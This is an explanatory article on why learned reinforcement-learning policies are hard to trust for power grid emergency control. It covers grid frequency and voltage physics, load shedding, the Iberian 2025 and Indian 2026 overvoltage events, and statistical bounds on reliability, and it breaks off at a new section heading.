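# Why grid emergency stability control is the hardest case for trusting learned policies

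## What emergency control does, and what a learned policy would change

Emergency control is the set of automatic actions meant to keep a power grid from collapsing after a severe disturbance, such as a short circuit or the sudden loss of a power station. The most familiar is load shedding, which disconnects some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. Relays carry out most emergency actions today. A relay measures frequency or voltage and opens a circuit breaker when the reading crosses a value that engineers chose long before the disturbance. Over the past decade, researchers have trained neural networks in simulators to choose the actions instead. The result is a learned policy, a rule for choosing actions that nobody wrote by hand. Letting a learned policy operate the breakers is harder to justify than most uses of machine learning, partly because of the physics of the grid.

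### How a disturbance becomes a blackout

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so power stations must produce what customers consume from moment to moment. When they do, the grid's frequency stays at 50 cycles per second (hertz, Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America, and the large generators turn in step with it. When a power station drops out, customers keep drawing the same power, and the missing part comes from the kinetic energy of the generators still turning, which engineers call inertia. The generators slow down, and the frequency falls. *Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, explains that inertia can cover a shortfall for only a few seconds, roughly the time the valves and turbines of the remaining stations need to raise their output.

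The swing equation gives the speed of the fall. Let H, the inertia constant, be the number of seconds for which the generators could supply their full rated power from kinetic energy alone. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a loss of 1% of the energy costs about half a percent of the frequency, which is where the 2 comes from:

df/dt = f0 · ΔP / (2H)

Here f0 is the normal frequency and ΔP is production minus consumption, as a share of system capacity. If a 50 Hz grid with H = 4 seconds is running at full capacity and loses 10% of its generation, the frequency falls at 50 × 0.10 / 8, or about 0.6 Hz per second, before anything responds. It reaches 49 Hz after 1.6 seconds and 47.5 Hz after 4 seconds.

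If the lost station had heavy rotors, the grid also loses their inertia, and the rate in the example rises to about 0.7 Hz per second. Motors have the opposite effect, because many draw less power as they slow. Denholm and colleagues estimate that this reduces total load by 1% to 2% for each 1% drop in frequency. In their own example, a 60 Hz grid of 30 gigawatts (GW) loses 1 GW, and the motors' response lengthens the time before load shedding starts from 1.8 seconds to 2.2.

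A frequency dip of one or two hertz can disconnect generators, because turbines tolerate only a narrow band of speeds and their protection disconnects them outside it. Some units disconnect before the frequency falls that far. For ENTSO-E's *System Defence Plan* (2022), a draft study by the association of European transmission operators, the operators of Continental Europe reported about 19 GW of generation that disconnects between 49.8 and 49.0 Hz, and a further 45 GW that does so at 48.0 Hz. A power shortfall can therefore grow as the falling frequency disconnects more generation. The study counts the grid as blacked out below 47.5 Hz.

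Unlike frequency, voltage is local, so it can sag in one city and stay normal in the next. Too much voltage damages equipment, and too little stalls motors. *Adaptive Power System Emergency Control using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes a problem that many US utilities have had. A short circuit briefly pulls the voltage down, the motors of household air conditioners stall, and the stalled motors keep the voltage low for several seconds after the short circuit has ended. But the recovery standard used in the paper requires the voltage to return to 80% of normal within 0.33 seconds, 90% within 0.5 seconds and 95% within 1.5 seconds.

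A grid loses synchronism when its generators, or whole parts of it, no longer turn in step and must separate. During a short circuit near a power station, the station cannot send out its power, but steam or water keeps driving the turbine, so the rotor speeds up and runs ahead of the others. If breakers isolate the fault quickly enough, magnetic forces pull the rotor back into step. Otherwise it slips out. In a four-generator test model that Huang and colleagues used, for example, the grid withstands a certain fault for 0.583 seconds and loses synchronism if the fault lasts any longer.

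These mechanisms combine in a cascade. Protection disconnects an overloaded line, and its power moves to the neighbouring lines, which then overload too. Voltage sags as the remaining paths grow longer, generators drop out, and the frequency falls. The grid can collapse even when every device works as designed. According to IEEE's overview *Power system stability*, instability can spread into a large blackout within seconds. The blackout of the US Pacific Southwest in September 2011 took 11 minutes, but Huang (2023), in the lecture *Convergence of AI, Physics, Computing, and Control for Intelligent Power System Control*, points out that several of its events came less than five seconds apart.

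### The actions in use today

Under-frequency load shedding (UFLS) disconnects customers in steps as the frequency falls past set values. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017), the EU code on electricity emergencies, requires the countries of Continental Europe to disconnect 5% of national load at 49 Hz and to reach 45% by 48 Hz, in at least six steps of no more than 10% each. Ireland, a much smaller grid, starts at 48.85 Hz and must reach 60% by 48.5 Hz. The code also requires operators to avoid adding deliberate delay to the operating time of relays and breakers.

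In the earlier example of a 10% shortfall, suppose a country spaces its six steps evenly, disconnecting 5% of the load at 49 Hz and 8% at every 0.2 Hz below that. The first step halves the shortfall, and the frequency then falls at about 0.3 Hz per second. About 0.6 seconds later it reaches 48.8 Hz, and the second step disconnects another 8%. The scheme has now disconnected 13% of the load to cover a shortfall of 10%, and the frequency starts to rise. This calculation leaves out the help that comes from the remaining stations and from slowing motors, so a real grid would follow a somewhat different path. The scheme would still be coarse, because the relays react only to frequency and don't measure the size of the loss.

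Under-voltage load shedding (UVLS) does the same for voltage. A relay at a substation disconnects local load when the voltage there stays below a set value for a set time. These relays are fast, but they do not communicate. Huang and colleagues note that substations may therefore shed load that the grid could have kept.

Generator tripping disconnects a generator to lower a frequency that has risen too high. Near a fault, it can also relieve the other machines enough for them to stay in step. Dynamic braking helps machines stay in step without disconnecting a generator. A switch connects a very large resistor, which absorbs the surplus energy that would otherwise speed up the rotors, though operating limits allow only brief use. The brake in Huang and colleagues' test model is rated at 400 megawatts. Controlled islanding, the most drastic of the usual measures, deliberately splits the grid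 along lines chosen to keep generation and load fairly balanced in each part, before the grid splits at random.

Engineers often build these measures into a remedial action scheme, also called a special protection scheme, which takes a preplanned action when it detects a predefined condition. A typical rule might trip a particular generator if two specified lines open while the flow on them exceeds a certain level. ENTSO-E contrasts such schemes, which are usually centralised and built for a limited set of triggers, with distributed ones such as UFLS, which should help in many kinds of event. It says defence schemes of either kind raise the probability that the grid returns to a stable state but cannot guarantee it.

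All these settings come from offline studies. Engineers pick a few operating conditions, such as a winter evening peak and a quiet summer night, simulate a list of disturbances in each, and choose thresholds that keep the grid stable in all these cases. The relay then uses these settings until someone revises them, a practice that Huang and colleagues call "set-and-forget". For actions that operators start by hand, the studies produce a look-up table. Each row pairs a studied condition with an action, and the operator has to find the row closest to what the screens show, then decide when to apply it. In 2011, operators in the Southwest did not even have time to understand what was happening.

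Meanwhile, the grid is moving away from the studied conditions. Wind turbines, solar panels and batteries connect through power electronics and add little or no inertia. *Definition and classification of power system stability*, by an IEEE task force, revised the standard definitions from 2004 because such equipment had changed how grids behave. ENTSO-E's study simulated the European defence plan under sudden imbalances of up to 10% of load, for 2022 and 2030. On the day of highest renewable output in 2030, the quantity that corresponds to 2H in the swing equation is 3.1 seconds, compared with 8 in the example above. A 10% imbalance then changes the frequency at 1.6 Hz per second, while the study takes 1 Hz per second as the most that present protection schemes can manage. It concludes that the plan works well for imbalances up to about 5% if the grid stays connected. It did not examine a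 split grid, which it expects to be a more severe test.

### Emergency control beside prevention and balancing

We can learn only a little about emergency control from learned policies for preventive control, which acts before anything has gone wrong. Under the N-1 rule, operators run the grid with enough margin to survive the loss of any single major component, and they shift production between power stations to keep that margin. They pay for it every day, whether or not a disturbance comes. Emergency control costs almost nothing on an ordinary day and acts after a disturbance that the margin did not cover.

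Slow balancing deals with ordinary mismatches between supply and demand. In Continental Europe, reserves in power stations correct frequency deviations of up to 0.2 Hz, and further adjustments follow over minutes. An error in balancing causes a small deviation that the next adjustment can correct.

Much of the research on learned grid control concerns this slower kind of operation. In the *Learning to Run a Power Network* competitions, programs learn to reroute power so that no line overheats. According to *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026), the competition approaches do not assess stability, so they may accept an operating point from which a fault would bring the grid down. Good results in the competitions do not carry over to the seconds after a fault.

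### What a learned policy would do instead

Most of the proposed policies come from reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. At each step the program receives a description of the current situation, the state. It selects an action and gets back a reward, a number that scores what followed. The policy is the rule that leads from states to actions. Training adjusts it to raise the return, the sum of all rewards from now to the end of the trial, in which later rewards count for less:

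R = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1

Huang and colleagues' paper uses deep reinforcement learning, with a neural network that estimates the return of each available action in the current state. The policy takes the action with the highest estimate. Early in training, the program often picks actions at random to test their effects, and it does so less often as the estimates improve.

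The trials take place in a simulator that solves the equations of the grid in steps of a few thousandths of a second. For the dynamic brake, the state consists of the speeds and angles of four generators at four successive moments, since a single snapshot would not show how they are changing. Every tenth of a second, the policy chooses whether the brake is on or off. The reward subtracts a small amount for departures from normal speed, 2 points for each tenth of a second the brake is on, and 1,000 points if the generators lose synchronism. Keeping the brake on for a whole 30-second trial therefore loses 600 points, which is less than the penalty for losing synchronism once. The designer uses these penalties to set the policy's priorities, but they can only discourage a loss of synchronism that the engineer would like to forbid outright, and the designer has to choose their sizes by judgement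 and experiment.

Learned policies are attractive for emergency control because a fixed threshold, tuned by engineers to a few studied cases, may shed too much load in one event and too little in another. The threshold can also become unsuitable as conditions on the grid change. For example, a district full of rooftop solar panels may draw little power from the grid at noon, so disconnecting it then provides little relief. The European code therefore counts netted demand, meaning consumption less local generation. A policy that reads voltages and loads across a region could in principle shed the right amount in the right places and coordinate substations whose relays now act alone. Huang and colleagues tested this idea for under-voltage load shedding on a small model grid in 2019.

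Learned policies are also faster than model predictive control, a rival technique that uses a model of the grid to compute the best action during the event. Both can adapt to the event, but Huang's lecture gives 63.3 seconds for model predictive control on a 300-node test grid and 0.7 seconds for a trained network, when the action is needed in under five. The trained network is faster because the heavy computation is done during training, in the weeks before the event. The simulator can also produce as many extreme events as training needs, whereas such events are rare on the real grid.

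That last advantage also creates the main difficulty. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (2026), part of the appeal of reinforcement learning for power systems is that explicit models of all the dynamics may be unattainable as renewable sources spread. Researchers therefore describe these methods as model-free. But an emergency policy learns inside a simulator, which is itself a model. If the simulator misrepresents how air conditioners stall or how solar inverters respond to a deep voltage dip, the policy learns from the error, and its training score doesn't reveal this. Engineers also use simulators to choose fixed thresholds, but a threshold is easier to inspect because anyone can read off what the relay will do at 48.8 Hz.

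### Five features that make trust hard to earn

Operators normally come to trust a new controller by using it, at first with low stakes and close supervision. Five features of emergency control make this difficult.

Extreme grid events are rare and unlike one another. A collapse on the scale of the one in Spain and Portugal in April 2025 threatens any one grid perhaps once in decades. ENTSO-E traces extreme events to exceptional technical failures, outside forces and human error, and says they vary so much in cause and consequence that most utilities do not specifically design for them. Success in one event is therefore weak evidence about the next. Each time an emergency scheme has to act is called a demand, and a policy may face distribution shift, a difference between the situations it was trained or tested on and those it encounters in use, on its first demand.

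Emergency control actions are effectively irreversible because they cannot be undone soon enough to change the outcome. Crews can reconnect customers later, and a tripped generator can restart, but in the example the frequency falls from 50 to 47.5 Hz in four seconds. A controller that acts every tenth of a second can shed more load, but it cannot restore any in time. The European code also requires large grid users that an operator disconnects to stay off until they receive further instructions. Failing to act is just as irreversible, because an action that would have saved the grid at one second may be useless at three.

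No person can review an emergency control decision before it takes effect, because the whole sequence from measurement to open breaker takes less time than reading an alarm. In slower operation, a program can propose a change and an engineer can think it over, which catches many mistakes. In an emergency, people can exercise judgement only beforehand, when they decide whether to install the policy and what limits to set on it, or afterwards, when they investigate.

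Nobody can safely run a full field test of a learned policy, because that would mean putting it in charge of a heavily loaded grid during a severe fault and risking the supply of the customers it is meant to protect. Engineers can test relays one at a time by feeding in a false reading and checking that the breaker opens. This covers most of what matters for a frequency relay, because its behaviour depends on one measured number. The load-shedding network of 2019 takes 110 numbers as input, and even ten possible values for each would make 10¹¹⁰ combinations, far too many to test this way.

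Finally, there is little validation data, meaning records of real events that could be used to check the policy or the simulator behind it. Large disturbances are rare, and Huang and colleagues note that labelled examples are sparse or missing in the power industry. Each record also shows only what happened with the relays and settings in service that day. To find out what would have happened if a learned policy had shed different customers half a second earlier, an engineer has to go back to the simulator.

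## What blackout investigations show about the events

The few records that exist come mostly from investigations of blackouts and near misses. Two recent investigations cover, almost second by second, the kind of event that an emergency controller would face. On 28 April 2025 the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed 84 seconds after their voltage began to climb. On 13 May 2026 India lost 8,963 megawatts (MW) of renewable generation in 16 seconds, more than three times what Spain had lost by the time its collapse became unstoppable, but the Indian grid stayed up. Excess voltage drove both events, and both grids shed load, although load shedding was the wrong remedy in Spain.

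### How voltage rises out of control

Research on voltage emergencies has mostly dealt with voltage that falls too low, as in Huang and colleagues' air-conditioner problem. The Iberian grid failed when voltage rose too high. As Bialek (2026) explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, coils and capacitors in an alternating-current grid store a little energy and return it twice in every cycle. Engineers call this back-and-forth flow reactive power and, by convention, say that coils absorb it and capacitors produce it. Reactive power does no useful work, but absorbing it lowers the voltage nearby and producing it raises the voltage.

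Reactive power does not travel well. The amount that flows between the two ends of a line is roughly

Q = V · ΔV / X

where V is the voltage at the receiving end, ΔV is the voltage difference between the ends, and X is the line's reactance, which grows with its length. On a 400 kilovolt (kV) line with a reactance of 30 ohms, a difference of 10 kV moves about 133 megavars (Mvar, the unit of reactive power). On a line twice as long, the same difference moves half as much. Operators can tolerate only small differences in voltage, so they have to correct a voltage problem with equipment close to it.

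A power line acts as both a capacitor and a coil. Its capacitance produces reactive power in proportion to the square of the voltage, which changes little. Its inductance absorbs reactive power in proportion to the square of the current, which changes a great deal over a day. A heavily loaded line therefore pulls the voltage down and a lightly loaded one pushes it up, which is why operators often switch some lines off at night. For the same reason, reducing the flow of power through the grid, including by disconnecting customers, tends to raise the voltage.

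### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

It was an ordinary spring morning, mild and sunny. Wind and solar plants, most of them in the south-west, supplied about 70% of Spain's generation. Red Eléctrica (2025), which operates Spain's transmission grid, reported that inertia was above the level ENTSO-E recommends. Voltage control was weaker, with only ten conventional power stations providing it, fewer than usual, and few of them in the south-west. Spanish rules required wind and solar plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to the power they produced, regardless of voltage, while Portugal required its larger wind and solar plants to help control voltage.

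Half an hour before the collapse, voltage, frequency and power flows began to oscillate. The first episode, from 12:03 to 12:08, had a frequency of 0.63 cycles per second, and investigators traced it to the controls of one renewable plant. In the second, from 12:19 to 12:22, generators in Iberia swung slowly against generators in eastern Europe, a pattern that operators know well. The Spanish and French operators followed their agreed protocol by reconnecting lines that had been out of use, reducing exports to France and switching the direct-current link between the two countries to a constant flow. Spain also disconnected some of its shunt reactors, large coils at substations that absorb reactive power.

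The oscillations had died away by 12:32, but most of these steps had raised the voltage. Extra lines and smaller exports reduced the power on each line, and fewer reactors were absorbing reactive power. The change to the direct-current link had no direct effect on voltage, but it kept Spain exporting at the same rate after it began to lose generation. At 12:32 the voltage was still below 420 kV, within the permitted range.

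ENTSO-E set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate the blackout. The sequence of events below comes from ENTSO-E's briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), with further detail from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* and the trade journal Modern Power Systems.

| Time | Seconds since 12:32:00 | What happened |
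|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | 0 to 57 | Voltage rises. Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW. Small wind and solar plants drop another 208 MW, and the load on local networks grows by about 317 MW. |
| 12:32:57 | 57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects because of overvoltage, with 355 MW of generation behind it. |
| 12:33:16 | 76 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz disconnect (727 MW). |
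| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | 77 to 78 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect (928 MW). |
| 12:33:19 | 79 | Iberia starts to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe. Load shedding begins. |
| 12:33:20.5 | 80.5 | The link to Morocco opens because of low frequency. |
| 12:33:21.5 | 81.5 | The alternating-current lines to France open. |
| 12:33:24 | 84 | The direct-current link to France shuts down and the whole system collapses. |

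The usual figure for Spain's loss in the first 78 seconds, just over 2.5 gigawatts (GW), is the sum of the 208, 317, 355, 727 and 928 MW in the table. It leaves out the 500 MW by which the large plants reduced their output. That reduction still mattered because the plants absorbed less reactive power as their output fell.

Each loss made the next one more likely. When a plant disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power and its lines carried less current. Both effects raised the voltage further, until it reached the limit at which another plant would disconnect. The losses therefore came closer together. The first Badajoz substation was lost nineteen seconds after Granada, and the second about a third of a second later.

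No short circuit or single breakdown started the cascade. Red Eléctrica said that most major incidents have a clear origin of that kind, but attributed this one to a combination of factors that goes beyond the N-1 rule. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, every calculation the operators had coordinated that morning showed that the grid satisfied the rule. Testing an emergency controller against the standard list of disturbances, each the loss of one line or power station, would not have covered this event.

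The plants also did not behave as the rules required. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, but the Granada transformer disconnected when the voltage on its 400 kV side was 417.9 kV. The panel found that some plants had set their overvoltage protection below the required thresholds and that others disconnected with no delay to let a brief spike pass. Digital Substation counts at least ten disconnections that broke the rules. A simulator built from the written requirements would have kept those plants running, so a policy trained in it would have learned on a sturdier grid than the real one.

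### Why load shedding could not save Iberia

The relays that shed load respond to frequency, which fell late. While Iberia was still in step with the rest of Europe, generators across the continent shared the shortfall and kept the frequency from falling far. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) places the "point of no return" after the third group of losses, at 12:33:18. Load shedding began about a second later, at 12:33:19, and ran until 12:33:22.

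The panel found that the relays had worked as required, and ENTSO-E's briefing describes them as "unable to stop the blackout due to its overvoltage nature". Bialek concludes that they made the overvoltage worse. Disconnecting customers removed motors and other equipment that absorb reactive power, and it reduced the flow on the lines. Both effects raised the voltage while more generators were disconnecting because it was already too high. The Spanish government's own inquiry had concluded in June 2025 that load shedding may have added to the voltage rise, according to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by 'overvoltage' and 'chain reaction' says Spain*.

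According to Bialek, the investigation found that blocking load shedding would not have prevented the blackout. The shedding that took place did not prevent it either. These findings do not rule out that shedding a different amount or choosing different districts would have worked, but any shedding would have pushed the voltage in the same direction. The learned policies described so far for load shedding choose how much load to disconnect and where. On this evidence, a policy limited to those choices would probably have had no good option by 12:33:19.

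The panel's simulations suggest that absorbing more reactive power could have prevented the blackout. At 12:32, Spain had about 58% of its shunt-reactor capacity connected. The rest was available, but a person had to decide to connect it and then carry out the switching, and there was not enough time. In France, by Bialek's account, about half of the reactors can connect automatically when voltage rises quickly. More inertia, the remedy many people expect for a grid with a lot of solar power, would not have helped. In the simulations, Iberia lost synchronism even with higher inertia, because the generators that disconnected took away too much of the magnetic force that keeps a grid synchronized.

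A learned policy could have used the reactors only if it had voltage readings and switches it could operate. With those in place, a relay that connects a reactor at a set voltage might also have worked. The panel recommended automatic control of the reactors, a much smaller change than a learned policy and one whose behaviour an engineer can inspect.

The panel also recommends that automatic schemes in defence plans detect fast voltage changes and oscillations before the standard measures fail. Load shedding should take account of rooftop solar and other small generators, for instance through reverse-power blocking, which stops the relay from opening a local line that is sending power back to the grid. Such a scheme adapts to the state of the grid, but through conditions that a person has written down. The panel also wants operators to see power flows on each local line in real time and to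 hold joint drills with power producers and local network companies.

### India, 13 May 2026

Khavda, in the Indian state of Gujarat, is the world's largest single-site renewable energy complex. Its solar and wind plants export their power over dedicated 765 kV lines. Singh (2026), in *Inside the Khavda power grid scare*, summarises the findings of an eight-member committee that India's power ministry appointed to investigate Khavda's sudden disconnection. The disturbance began when a 400 kV line between Madhya Pradesh and Gujarat failed at 14:02:39. The voltage dipped across western India, including at Khavda.

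Solar and wind plants connect to the grid through inverters, which convert their output into alternating current that matches the grid's. The inverters at Khavda have a low-voltage ride-through mode, which keeps the plant connected during a voltage dip. The plants stayed connected through the first dip, and output rose by 300 MW at about 14:03. Shortly afterwards, the voltage at nearly all the plants in the complex began to oscillate with a period of a little over two seconds. The oscillations grew, and between 14:05:40 and 14:06:27 the voltage reached the limit for low-voltage ride-through three times.

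At 14:09:31 the voltage dropped to 680 kV, about 11% below normal, and stayed there for about five seconds. The plants raised their output of reactive power, which supports voltage, from about 145 to 900 Mvar. The voltage then rebounded, reaching 894 kV, 17% above normal, at 14:09:51. The committee found that the plants kept producing reactive power during the overvoltage because their controls mishandled the switch from low-voltage to high-voltage mode. Plants disconnected, overvoltage protection opened 17 high-voltage lines within about 16 seconds, and by 14:10:02 the complex had no power.

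India runs its five regional grids as one, so the loss affected the whole country. The frequency fell to 49.39 Hz, below the permitted minimum of 49.50 Hz. Under-frequency relays in several regions disconnected customers, other protection schemes acted, and the frequency stopped falling. The committee credited these automatic actions with preserving the grid. The same dip in Continental Europe would not have triggered the first mandatory step of load shedding.

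These two cascades of disconnections at high voltage ended in opposite ways, probably because of where the high voltage was when the relays acted. At Khavda, the opening of the 17 lines isolated the complex and its overvoltage from the rest of the Indian grid, which was left with a shortage of power that load shedding could correct. In Spain, the overvoltage was in the same grid as the customers, and it kept worsening the shortage as the relays shed load. The size of the Indian grid must have helped too, since a given loss of power changes the frequency of a large system less.

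The committee emphasised the slow response of the equipment that supplies reactive power and the improper change of mode. But Adani Green Energy, one of the companies that operate plants at Khavda, told Singh that its plant met the applicable codes and that stability was "a system-wide responsibility". If each plant passed its own tests and the complex still failed, a simulator that represents each plant correctly may miss what happens when many of them act together. Bialek says of grids in general that engineers understand single inverters well, but not yet how thousands of them behave together.

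### How the right action changes

In these events, operators and automatic controls often responded correctly to one problem in a way that made the next one worse. In Spain, reconnecting lines and reducing exports was the correct response to oscillations at 12:20, but it left the grid more exposed to overvoltage at 12:32. The inverters at Khavda correctly produced reactive power at 14:09:31, but should no longer have been producing it twenty seconds later. Load shedding was the right response in India, but in Spain it contributed to the cascade.

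A frequency relay cannot distinguish a shortage of generation from a collapse driven by high voltage, because it doesn't measure voltage. A learned policy that reads voltages and frequencies from many substations could in principle tell them apart and respond differently to each, which counts in favour of learned control. But a team that built a training set for Spain in early 2025 from past blackouts and published research would have had little reason to include a cascade driven by high voltage. ENTSO-E calls the Iberian event the first blackout of its kind in Europe, and Bialek says that overvoltage had until then received much less research attention than undervoltage.

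In both Spain and India, however, high voltage disconnected renewable plants whose handling of reactive power had made the voltage problem worse. Power Magazine reports that the panel found the root causes in Iberia so similar to those of a 2024 grid incident in south-east Europe that it amended two recommendations from the earlier investigation. A simulator designed today would include these mechanisms. That would prepare a policy for another event like Iberia or Khavda, but it gives less assurance about a new kind of event.

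Inverters may also make new kinds of events more common. Bialek argues that as they replace large rotating machines, software increasingly determines how a grid behaves, and the software can have unexpected effects. The first oscillation in Iberia was one such effect. He recalls that around 2010 power engineers agreed that wind and solar could not exceed about 20 to 25% of a system's power without serious problems. The limit in Ireland is now 80%, so engineers have also erred by being too cautious. Because grids have changed so quickly, records of older blackouts come from grids that behaved differently.

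### How long people had

In Spain, operators had at most 78 seconds between the start of the voltage rise and the point of no return. Over the half hour before that, they had seen oscillations and dealt with them, and ten quiet minutes had followed. After the second oscillation, Red Eléctrica asked for another power station to help control the voltage, but it could not start before the collapse. The reactors needed less time than a power station, but still more than the operators had. The time an operator has to act depends as much on how quickly the equipment can respond as on when the first sign appears.

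India's operators had more time to act. The oscillations at Khavda were visible for about six minutes, and more than seven minutes passed between the line fault and the loss of the complex. But the final stage, from the deep voltage dip to complete disconnection, took 31 seconds. To prevent the disconnection, someone would have had to recognise during the oscillations that the inverters might react dangerously to the next large voltage swing, and then reduce the complex's output.

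The US Pacific Southwest blackout of September 2011 shows that even a longer warning may not be enough. It began with the loss of a single 500 kV line in Arizona and unfolded over 11 minutes, more than eight times as long as the Spanish operators had, but the operators still could not make sense of it in time. Eleven minutes is short for working out, across several control rooms, which line is overloaded and what will disconnect next, though it may be long enough for one well-understood decision.

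An automatic controller removes the delay between seeing and acting, but the measurements are still hard to interpret. In Spain, the voltage on the 400 kV grid was within its legal limits for most of the time available to act. A learned policy would have received the operators' readings sooner, but no measurement showed the settings at which individual plants would disconnect, which was the information that mattered.

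### What the investigators could not establish

Several basic questions about the first 78 seconds of the Iberian blackout remain open despite an unusually thorough investigation. More than 75 experts worked on the factual report of October 2025 with over 300 gigabytes of data, according to heise's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*. The final report, published five months later, runs to 472 pages.

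The most important gap in the evidence concerns small generators. The load on local networks rose by about 317 MW in the first minute. Investigators attribute part of the rise to rooftop solar panels that disconnected and part to equipment that draws more power when the voltage is higher, but they cannot say how much belongs to each. Neither the transmission operator nor the local network companies could see panels of this size. Records from two manufacturers of solar inverters showed panels disconnecting as the voltage rose, but the investigators could not examine this in depth, as Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) notes. In lecture slides, Cambridge's Energy Policy Research Group (EPRG, 2026) also attributes the many unexplained disconnections to poor visibility of small generators.

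Some of the larger losses are also unexplained. Small wind and solar plants totaling 208 MW stopped for unknown reasons. In the last group of losses before the point of no return, overvoltage protection disconnected some plants, but the panel could not find the cause of most of the losses in that group. The group's size is uncertain because plant records add up to about 930 MW, while the change in frequency implies more than 1,100 MW.

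For the first Badajoz substation, a phasor measurement unit, which records voltage and current with precise time stamps, shows 435.4 kV at the moment of disconnection, just above the legal limit. But each reading is calculated over a short stretch of time, so this one may already include the voltage rise caused by the disconnection. It is therefore unclear from that reading whether high voltage caused the plant to disconnect or resulted from it. According to Digital Substation, there were also too few of these instruments to reconstruct the earlier oscillations fully.

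Records of the emergency action were also incomplete. Red Eléctrica reported in June 2025 that load shedding on the transmission grid had worked, but that it lacked the information to assess shedding in the local distribution networks that serve customers. The final report later found the schemes' performance consistent with the requirements. S&P Global reported that some of Spain's measuring equipment stopped when the power failed, which delayed the final data for the day. Sources also differ on when the event ended. ENTSO-E gives 12:33:24, Digital Substation's summary gives 12:33:29, and the Spanish government's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee for the analysis* (2025) gives 12:33:30, the moment of zero voltage.

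The panel also had trouble obtaining data that did exist. Portugal and France delivered theirs on time, but several Spanish network companies and power producers did not supply good-quality data, and some was still missing when the factual report appeared. The panel recommended a permanent framework for sharing data, so that investigators need not negotiate access after each incident, and a standard procedure for saving a model of the whole grid immediately after a major event. It had lacked both.

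These gaps limit how well anyone can check a simulator against the blackout. One simulator could reproduce the first minute by disconnecting 317 MW of rooftop solar, and another by adding 317 MW of demand. Both would match the recorded load on the local networks. They would give different results for the next event, because the solar panels in the first simulator would disconnect again at a certain voltage, while the extra demand in the second would grow smoothly. Policies trained in the two simulators could learn different actions, and the records would not be enough to tell which policy to trust, even though this is the best-documented blackout in recent European history.

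### The events that nobody investigates

Case reports cover a skewed sample. In Europe, the law requires an expert panel for incidents that reach scale 2 or 3 on a common classification, where 3 is a blackout. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026) reproduces the final report, whose classification chapter lists the thresholds. The loss of generation in Spain counted as scale 2 because it exceeded 3,000 MW within 15 minutes. The high voltage in Spain did not count because it stayed more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds, and the scale counts only overvoltages longer than 30 seconds. The oscillations did not cross a threshold either.

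If something had stopped the cascade at 12:33:18, when about 2.5 GW had been lost, the event would probably not have reached scale 2 on any of these measures. No panel would have had to convene, and the incident might have left only a short entry in an operator's log. Yet it would have been more useful than the actual blackout for evaluating emergency control, because it would show what stops such a cascade.

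Rouco (2026), in *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025*, names three serious earlier incidents in the Spanish grid, in 1977, 1987 and 1994, that did not become blackouts and are little known outside the industry. Khavda got its own committee because the loss was the largest of its kind in India's history. Smaller successful interventions get far less attention. Blackout reports therefore mostly cover cases where automatic schemes failed, and readers cannot work out from them how often the schemes are called on or how often they succeed.

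Simulations were used to estimate what would have happened in Spain if load shedding had been blocked, or if the grid had had more inertia or more reactive power. The investigators knew the state of the grid only in part, so the results are most convincing when they do not depend on the uncertain details. The finding on inertia seems to meet this condition, because even much higher inertia would not have kept Iberia synchronised with the rest of Europe. It is less certain whether connecting a particular reactor at 12:32:40 would have been enough, and the answer might change with the assumed behaviour of the rooftop solar panels.

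The relays' contribution in India is also uncertain. The frequency stopped falling after they disconnected customers, but power station reserves and slowing motors were also helping to balance the grid. If the relays had shed half as much load, or none, the frequency might have settled a little lower, or it might have dropped far enough to disconnect more generators.

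## How many events it would take to establish reliability

The Spanish and Indian records leave doubt about how much load shedding harmed or helped. Even if investigators could settle such doubts and score every demand on a learned policy as a success or a failure, the policy would need a long run of successes before an engineer could call it reliable, and severe events are infrequent.

### The bound from a clean record

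Let p be the probability that the policy fails on a demand. If demands are independent and p stays the same, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A long clean record is unlikely if p is high, so statisticians usually rule out any p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest value that remains satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the 95% upper bound on the failure probability p after n failure-free demands is about 3/n. After ten failure-free demands, the exact bound is 26%. Lowering it to 1% takes 299, because 0.99²⁹⁸ is just over 0.05 and 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under it. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, explain that 95% confidence here means a system worse than the bound would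 have had at most a 5% chance of passing every test. This is different from a 95% probability that the system meets the bound.

The table turns demands into years, assuming that each grid has one severe event a year.

| Failure probability ruled out | Failure-free demands | One grid | 30 grids | 30 grids, ten kinds of event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 10% | 29 | 29 years | 1 year | 10 years |
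| above 5% | 59 | 59 years | 2 years | 20 years |
| above 1% | 299 | 299 years | 10 years | 100 years |
| above 0.1% | 2,995 | 2,995 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |

The column for 30 grids optimistically assumes that their events and policies are interchangeable, but a policy trained on one grid's substations cannot simply run on another's. The last column assumes that there are ten equally common kinds of event, that success with one kind is no evidence about another, and that operators want the same bound for each.

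A failure probability of 1% would mean one failed demand per century on a single grid, but one every three or four years across all 30 grids. A policy with a true failure probability of 0.1%, much better than the target, still has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 299 demands. A single failure raises the number of demands needed to 473.

### How often grids call on load shedding

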